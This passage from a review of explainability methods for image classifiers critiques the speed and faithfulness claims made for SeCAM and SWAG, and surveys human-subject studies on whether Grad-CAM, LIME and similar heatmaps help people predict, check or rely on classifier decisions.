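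This matters for the conclusions Cao and colleagues draw. In their hummingbird example, they infer that ResNet-50 relied mainly on the body and head, Inception on the beak and head, and VGG-16 especially on the beak. The beak's small size may have helped it rank highest. Showing the sum alongside the average would make any such effect visible without extra computation.

The sharp outlines can also make the method look more precise than it is. If SLIC divides the picture into 49 superpixels, as Cao and colleagues did for LIME, each superpixel is about as large as one cell of ResNet-50's 7×7 map. The outline of a beak then comes entirely from the colours in the photograph, since the classifier's feature maps contain no detail that fine.

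SeCAM does have one display advantage because it shows the selected patches in their original colours. When Inception mistook a coucal for an indigo bunting, a blue bird, the CAM heatmap covered the blue area that may have caused the mistake, while SeCAM left it visible. Outlining the brightest part of the heatmap on the original image would also keep the blue visible.

Cao and colleagues write that SeCAM's quantitative results equal or surpass LIME's, but their evidence for its accuracy consists of example pictures. They define IoU and a version of the energy-based pointing game for the comparison and report no scores for either. Even good scores would show localization, not faithfulness. They also mention a survey with "extremely satisfactory" results, without reporting the number of participants or their answers.

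SeCAM needs the network's feature maps and sometimes its gradients, so it can't explain a random forest or a classifier that only returns probabilities, although the paper calls it model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any classifier. It therefore lacks the generality that is LIME's main advantage over CAM. According to the paper, the result also depends too much on the chosen number of regions or threshold.

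### How much faster than LIME?

The main argument for SeCAM is its speed. Cao and colleagues report that explaining ResNet-50's classification of one hummingbird photograph took 236 seconds with LIME and 0.012 seconds with CAM, which is nearly 20,000 times faster. They report an average of about 2 seconds for SeCAM. The next table compares their measurements with those from other papers.

| Source and hardware | Network | Grad-CAM | CAM or gradients averaged over superpixels | LIME |
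|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, six RTX 2080 Ti | ResNet-50 | 0.9 s | 0.9–3.9 s | 236–247 s |
| Cao and colleagues, six RTX 2080 Ti | Inception | 0.8–1.3 s | 0.4–3.1 s | 283–286 s |
| Hartley and colleagues, Titan X | ResNet-50 | 0.03 s | 0.18 s | 4.8 s |
| Hartley and colleagues, Titan X | VGG-16 | 0.03 s | 0.12 s | 5.8 s |
| Lindl and colleagues, L40 | Inception | – | – | 4.4 s |

All three groups used about 1,000 samples for LIME. The L40 is newer and much faster than the RTX 2080 Ti, so we can't tell from its result alone how much of the gap comes from hardware. But hardware can't explain why LIME ran about 50 times as fast on the Titan X as on the RTX 2080 Ti with the same type of network, because the Titan X is the older card.

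The software must explain most of the difference. LIME took 236 seconds for 1,000 samples, or about a quarter of a second each, which would be typical of a program that runs the classifier on the main processor or sends it one image at a time with a lot of overhead. Grad-CAM was also slower in the tests by Cao and colleagues, taking 0.9 seconds compared with 0.03 in those by Hartley and colleagues, so Cao and colleagues' whole set-up seems to have been slow, not just LIME.

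The figure of 0.012 seconds for CAM has a different problem. It probably leaves out the forward pass that produces the feature maps, since Cao and colleagues say they measured only the time spent on explaining, and some of their CAM timings are as low as 0.001 seconds. If so, the ratio of 20,000 compares 1,000 slow passes for LIME with none for CAM. That ratio is 20 times the one the pass counts suggest.

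SeCAM, at 2 seconds, would be only two or three times as fast as a LIME that takes 4 to 6 seconds. This comparison is probably unfair to SeCAM, because the slow set-up increased its time too. SeCAM needs one forward pass, at most one backward pass, a run of SLIC and some averaging. SWAG, a similar method, does all of this in 0.12 to 0.18 seconds. On the same card, SWAG was 26 times as fast as LIME on ResNet-50 and 48 times as fast on VGG-16. A well-programmed SeCAM would probably have a similar advantage over LIME, far below the hundredfold difference in the SeCAM paper.

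### SWAG: averaging pixel gradients instead

SWAG (superpixels weighted by average gradients) runs one backward pass to the image, using guided backpropagation, and takes the largest absolute gradient over the three colour channels at each pixel. It then averages these values within about 300 SLIC superpixels. The gradients have the same resolution as the image, whereas SeCAM averages values that come from a coarse grid.

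Hartley and colleagues also changed how the superpixels form. One version adds the gradient to the colour and position that SLIC uses, and another replaces the colour with the gradient, so that borders separate areas of high and low importance to the network. Their evaluation, unlike SeCAM's, used the deletion metric on the ImageNet validation images. Lower deletion scores are better.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
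|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 |
| LIME, usual superpixels | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| LIME, gradient superpixels | 0.082 | 0.099 |
| SWAG, colour superpixels | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| SWAG, gradient superpixels | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| SWAG, colour superpixels but ordinary gradients | 0.134 | 0.190 |
| Guided backpropagation alone | 0.051 | 0.074 |

SWAG beats LIME with a small fraction of the computation. But most of the gap disappears when LIME uses the same kind of gradient superpixels, even with only about 50 of them, so the choice of regions matters more here than how they are weighted. Smaller regions also help in this test. Hartley and colleagues found that deletion scores kept improving as the number of superpixels rose, but localization got worse beyond 200 to 300.

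The last two rows show that SWAG's good scores depend on guided backpropagation. With ordinary gradients, it does worse than Grad-CAM. This is a serious concern because guided backpropagation's pictures hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in the layers nearest a network's output with random numbers. Hartley and colleagues ran what they call a sanity check, replacing the gradients with random noise or the output of an edge detector, and got worse deletion scores. This shows that the gradients carry more information than edges do, but not that SWAG's heatmap would change if the network had learned something else.

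Another test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), addresses the unfamiliar look of masked images by removing the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, training a new classifier on what is left, and measuring how much accuracy falls. On photographs of birds, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.173 for SWAG, 0.210 for LIME and 0.219 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. On dogs it was 0.320, 0.364 and 0.344 respectively. These scores are good evidence that SWAG finds areas that help to distinguish the classes, but only indirect evidence about what the original classifier used, because they come from newly trained classifiers.

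SWAG had no consistent advantage in localization. With ResNet-50, its lowest error rate was 50.7%, compared with 44.4% for Grad-CAM and 47.6% for a map that fades with distance from the centre of the picture.

### What slow methods cost researchers

Running time also affects how much evidence there is about a method. At the speeds Feng and colleagues measured, explaining all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes about an hour with Grad-CAM and 65 hours with Score-CAM. At 236 seconds per image, LIME would take four and a half months.

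Researchers therefore test slow methods on fewer images or leave them out. Gkartzonika and colleagues used 2,000 images because Score-CAM and RISE require so much computation. At that sample size, an Increase in Confidence of about 25% is uncertain by roughly two percentage points either way. When they kept only the top half of each heatmap on ResNet-50, Score-CAM scored 24.8%, L-CAM 24.1% and Grad-CAM 23.1%. Using the same images for every method makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but differences this small are weak evidence of which method is best. ROAR requires training 30 new classifiers for each explanation method and dataset, and Hartley and colleagues left RISE out of it because producing the explanations would have taken too long.

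Feng and colleagues left LIFT-CAM out of their measurements because they estimated that it would need a million forward passes, or ten minutes, per image, which would add up to 347 days for the validation set. That estimate applies to computing Shapley values by sampling, but LIFT-CAM approximates them in a single backward pass, so the comparison would have been feasible.

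## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge decisions

People can learn nothing from an explanation even when it is faithful. Researchers therefore also measure what people can do with explanations. The experiments use five different tasks.

| Task | Question put to participants | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which picture explains the prediction better? | Nothing beyond the participants' opinion |
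| Predicting the classifier | What will the classifier say about this new image? | Matching the classifier's output |
| Noticing errors | Is the classifier's answer right? | Matching the true label |
| Finding a shortcut | What does the classifier rely on? | Naming the known shortcut |
| Deciding with help | What is your own diagnosis or choice? | Deciding better than without the explanation |

An explanation that helps people with one task may not help them with another. A heatmap showing that a classifier relies on snow can help someone predict that it will label a husky in the snow "wolf", but it won't help them tell huskies from wolves. Preference is the weakest test, because there is no right answer to check it against. The DSEG-LIME ratings and the SeCAM survey both measured preference.

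### The first experiments with LIME and Grad-CAM

Ribeiro and colleagues used their deliberately bad wolf classifier to test LIME with 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told wolves and huskies apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

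Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might use. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The change from 12 to 25 is far too large to be due to chance. But the experiment had no group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. Others may have just described what LIME had highlighted. Their answers were correct because LIME's explanations of this classifier were correct, but a wrong explanation might have convinced them just as easily.

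The other experiments with people in the LIME paper used text. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning improved a classifier of newsgroup posts by reading LIME's explanations and deleting the words they considered irrelevant. Irrelevant features are easier to spot in text than in photographs, because a reader can see at once that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, while a patch of fur could matter for many reasons.

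Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with crowd workers on Guided Grad-CAM, the version of Grad-CAM that adds fine detail. Both compared it with other visualizations, and neither included a condition without one. One experiment tested whether workers could tell which class a visualization explains. For photographs containing two kinds of object, 43 workers saw a visualization for one of them and chose which it showed. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%, so 61% is a modest result. A neat cut-out of the object would probably have scored higher, even if the classifier had used something else.

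In the trust experiment, 54 workers compared visualizations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their explanations help people place trust in the better network. However, most of the preference was already present with guided backpropagation alone, which failed the randomization test by Adebayo and colleagues. The workers may have preferred clearer pictures, which happened to come from the better network. A harder test would include pairs in which the less accurate network produces the clearer picture.

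Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM themselves to find a shortcut in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%. Grad-CAM was useful in practice here, although counting the men and women in the training pictures would have revealed the same problem.

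### Predicting the classifier's output

People who understand how a classifier works should be able to predict how it will classify a new image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 participants who had a technical background. They predicted whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar training images with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these 12 images, but no one saw a heatmap for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

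The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back through its layers to the pixels. In pilot studies, most people preferred LRP to LIME because LRP follows the outlines of objects, which is partly why Alqaraawi and colleagues chose to test it.

Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph out of 14. The network was wrong on eight of the 14 photographs, so always predicting an error would have scored 57%. Participants expected the network to be right in 67% of cases. They correctly predicted 79% of its correct detections, but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses.

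The heatmaps also changed what people noticed. When participants listed what the network was sensitive to, 84% of the items listed by those who saw heatmaps were features a heatmap can mark, such as ears or legs. Among those who didn't see heatmaps, the share was 55%, and they more often mentioned colour or the background. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast.

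Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used the same idea with more participants and an important extra control. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without explanations.

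Each of three tasks had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps from different methods while studying, and one saw no heatmaps. The remaining group saw maps of eye-catching areas from a program that does not use the classifier. This control tests whether people do better merely because they have something extra to look at.

One task used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. Another used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses. For the wolves and the foxes, half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so recognizing the animals did not help participants. The table gives the percentage of participants' predictions that were correct, averaged over the three rounds, for six of the eight groups.

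| Heatmap seen while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Eye-catching areas, classifier not used | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion (hides one patch at a time) | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Pixel gradients | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy on wolves and huskies by 21 percentage points, while the maps that ignored the classifier did not raise it. This shows that a heatmap can help people discover a shortcut, and it is much better evidence than the original wolf experiment. On leaves, pixel gradients and SmoothGrad gave significant gains of about 10 points, but Grad-CAM's gain of 7 points was not significant. On foxes, no method helped, and the Grad-CAM group had the lowest score of all eight groups, though the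 differences could be due to chance.

Colin and colleagues argue that heatmaps show which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If a heatmap marks snow, anyone can say what the classifier is using, but if it marks a fox's ears, the viewer doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour mattered. In line with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. This pattern comes from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. But inaccuracy is unlikely to be Grad-CAM's main problem with the foxes, because on a ResNet-50 its map is exact before the ReLU.

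A contrastive method such as Finer-CAM might work better for the fox images. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a heatmap should answer the user's question, which here is why the classifier chose one species over the other. Viewers would still have to work out what mattered about the highlighted areas.

### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether a ResNet-34's answers were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Some groups also saw a heatmap from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for small areas that best preserve the class score. Another group saw a heatmap of the most prominent object, made without the classifier, and another saw the three most similar training images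 from the predicted class.

Each person judged 30 images. About a third were photographs the network classified correctly, a third were ordinary photographs it misclassified, and a third were adversarial images, which have tiny changes designed to make the network fail. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
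| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most prominent object, classifier not used | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM made practically no difference to people's accuracy. On ImageNet, people shown similar training images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM, but on dog breeds they did significantly worse than those shown no explanation. About two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who rejected every one would have scored about 67%. All five groups scored lower than that on dog breeds. The participants didn't know the error rate, but the result shows that people readily accept labels they can't check.

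Classifiers normally make far fewer mistakes, so Nguyen and colleagues also analyzed the results without the adversarial images, weighting them by how often each kind of case occurs in the original datasets. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepts every label with a confidence of at least 55% was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those shown one of the three heatmaps were right about 87% to 89% of the time.

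The heatmap made without the classifier was almost as good as the others, so much of the apparent benefit may have nothing to do with the classifier's reasons. A heatmap may just make people look more closely at the object, and those who saw the prominent object highlighted also rejected labels more often. On dog breeds, a similar confidence rule was right 81.1% of the time and beat every group except the one shown similar training images, which reached 82.9%.

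On ImageNet, machine learning researchers, like the other participants, did worse with Grad-CAM than with similar training images. The five researchers with Grad-CAM judged 68.0% of the images correctly, and the six with similar training images judged 76.7% correctly, but these groups are very small.

*HIVE* (2021), short for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, tested Grad-CAM and three other methods with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people trust even wrong predictions, and were not distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE's questionnaires for requesting fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, which vary greatly between people. This objection to the ratings is fair, but it is weaker against the finding that people couldn't identify wrong predictions,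 because those answers can be checked.

### Over-reliance, and tests with clinicians

Over-reliance means following a system's advice more often than its accuracy justifies. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, explanations of every kind tended to make people accept wrong labels on the adversarial dog images. The heatmaps often covered much of a dog's body without highlighting a feature that identifies the breed, and such a heatmap looks equally reasonable for a setter and a mountain dog.

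Explanations can also raise people's trust in a computer's predictions without containing any information. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether reviews were fake. Highlighting words raised their trust even when the words were chosen at random. Alqaraawi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which primary care physicians diagnosed balance disorders with a computer's help. Those who got fuller explanations became too willing to accept the computer's suggestions, although they knew it could be wrong. These explanations listed the inputs behind a diagnosis rather than showing heatmaps.

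*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested heatmaps with twelve clinicians who had expertise in dermatology. Each clinician examined ten photographs, each showing either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The classifier first predicted features that a dermatologist would name, such as "plaque" or "scale", and based its diagnosis on them. All the clinicians saw these features and could change them to see how the diagnosis responded. Half of them also saw heatmaps.

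The clinicians with heatmaps diagnosed 49 of 60 photographs correctly (81.7%), and those without diagnosed 45 of 60 correctly (75.0%). The p-value of 0.09 is from a one-tailed test, which considers only an improvement. Allowing for differences in either direction would roughly double it to 0.18. The result is therefore consistent with either a useful effect or no effect. Both groups also had the named features, so the experiment can't show what heatmaps would do without them.

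The heatmaps did not appear to increase reliance on the classifier. Clinicians agreed with its original diagnosis 78% of the time with heatmaps and 77% without. The classifier was right on 70% of these photographs.

Furby and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in which 104 people played blackjack with advice from a network that looked at the cards. With an accurate network, players who saw heatmaps chose the best move about 83% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% for players who had the same help without heatmaps. With a less accurate network, the figures were 84% to 87% with heatmaps and 76% to 84% without. Heatmaps may have helped people catch mistakes, but with only about 13 players per group, the pattern could also be chance.

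*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a review of 370 studies of human decisions made with AI assistance, about half of which provided explanations. The review found that the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. It covers many kinds of explanation and decision, so its result is not specific to CAM or LIME.

Guo and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits what to expect. Imagine an ideal decision-maker who has the image and the classifier's prediction and knows exactly how these relate to the truth. A heatmap computed from the same image and prediction cannot improve this person's decisions, because it contains nothing new. Real people overlook things, so a heatmap can help them by pointing these out. The most that anyone could gain from the available information is

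$$\Delta=\mathbb E_x\left[\max_a\mathbb E[u(a,s)\mid x]\right]-\max_a\mathbb E[u(a,s)],$$

where $x$ is the information, $a$ the decision, $s$ the truth and $u$ the payoff. The first term is the best average payoff with the information, and the second is the best without it.

Suppose the payoff in the test by Nguyen and colleagues is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is then about 0.67, because rejecting every label requires no information and is right two thirds of the time. If the photographs contain enough information for a perfect judgement, the first term is 1 and $\Delta$ is 0.33. People with Grad-CAM scored only 0.06 above the 0.67 baseline on ImageNet and fell below it on dog breeds.

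Guo and colleagues also estimated how much the ideal decision-maker would gain from different explanations of a chest X-ray classifier if the explanation were the only information available. The estimated gain was larger for similar X-rays than for LIME or SHAP. This agrees with the ImageNet result, where similar images had an advantage over Grad-CAM, but an explanation that is informative by itself may not be the one that helps people most.

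### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Masking tests and comparisons with human markings are cheap because they need no participants. They would be more valuable if a better score meant an explanation was more useful to people.

Nguyen and colleagues compared three localization scores of each heatmap with the share of participants who judged the image correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these scores are poor indicators of how useful a heatmap is.

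The true relation may be stronger than these correlations. On average, only about two people saw each image with a given heatmap, so the share who judged it correctly depended heavily on which people saw it, and this pushes correlations towards zero. The comparison covered only images that the network had classified correctly, for which a correct judgement meant accepting the label. The correlations therefore don't show whether a better-placed heatmap helps people reject a wrong prediction.

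Colin and colleagues compared usefulness with deletion scores and found a weak and, if anything, negative relation. Some of the least useful methods were among the best on deletion. This contradicts the assumption that a method with better deletion scores will be more useful, but the comparison included only six methods per task, and none helped people on the fox task, so it can't show that better deletion scores make explanations less useful.

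In all such comparisons, methods that differ in faithfulness also differ in how blurred or cluttered their pictures are, which may affect people just as much. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by changing only where the highlighting fell. They showed 200 participants wavy curves and told them, falsely, that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and the rest of the curve was random.

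The heatmap either highlighted this whole stretch or was shifted to cover only part of it. It never showed which class was right, so participants had to look at the shape of the curve underneath. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more, still with heatmaps. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Share of the right stretch that was highlighted | Correct predictions | Participants who could describe the rule |
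|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' predictions were clearly worse when the highlighting was 70% correct than when it was 100% correct, but a further drop to 55% hardly mattered. The effect of lowering correctness from 100% to 85% was unclear, as the data fit anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a small gain. Even with fully correct highlighting, only 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right.

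Baer and colleagues chose curves because people have no prior knowledge of them, whereas someone looking at a photograph can often recognize the relevant object even if the highlighting is slightly off. The level of correctness at which explanations stop helping may therefore be different for images. If it is the same, raising an explanation's correctness from 55% to 70% would greatly improve its measured correctness without helping users. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the poorest heatmaps were useless or misleading.

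### Information or reassurance?

These experiments could mean that heatmaps help with particular tasks, above all finding shortcuts, or that heatmaps mainly raise people's confidence without improving their judgements much.

The wolf experiment by Colin and colleagues best supports the first reading, because its control group saw maps that did not depend on the classifier, and those maps did not help. The second reading fits the results in *HIVE*, the results on adversarial dog images, and the answers Baer and colleagues collected about whether participants understood the AI. In the group with 70% correct highlighting, 40% of participants said they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did little better than guessing.

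The second reading is too strong as a general rule, however. In the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heatmaps slightly improved participants' predictions but did not change their confidence. Explanations of the wolf classifier made students trust it less. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, gradient heatmaps lowered participants' ratings of the dog classifier with a planted shortcut.

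A simpler account is that people react to where the colour falls, becoming suspicious when it is on snow and reassured when it is on the animal. This reaction helps when a classifier relies on something visibly separate from the object. It doesn't help people judge a single prediction if the heatmap covers the animal whether the label is right or wrong, as Nguyen and colleagues often observed on ImageNet. It also fails when the problem lies within the object, as with the foxes. A user should therefore not treat a heatmap centred on the object as evidence that a prediction is correct.

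### Improved methods have had little testing with people

The controlled experiments described here tested the original Grad-CAM or methods from other families. None compared an improved CAM or LIME method with its original on a task with a right answer. The ratings of DSEG-LIME compared new regions with the usual ones, but they measured preference. The main evidence that LIME's explanations of images are useful is still the experiment with 27 students.

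The closest comparison comes from Colin and colleagues, who tested pixel gradients against SmoothGrad, a method designed to make gradient maps less noisy. Compared with people who used pixel gradients, those who used SmoothGrad did 8 percentage points better on wolves and huskies, about equally well on leaves, and 4 points worse on foxes. These results are uncertain because each group had about 30 people, but they give no reason to assume that a technical improvement helps with every task.

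Testing small improvements on people also takes a lot of participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% level, researchers need roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people per group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual scores. It was about 8 percentage points among Grad-CAM users in the ImageNet experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Detecting a gain of 3 points would then take about 115 people per group, and a gain of 1 point more than 1,000. Their groups of about 30 could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points.

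Many improvements in masking scores are so small that they would hardly justify an experiment of this size. Such an experiment makes more sense for methods that visibly change the explanation. Finer-CAM would be a good candidate for the fox task, where ordinary Grad-CAM did not help people.
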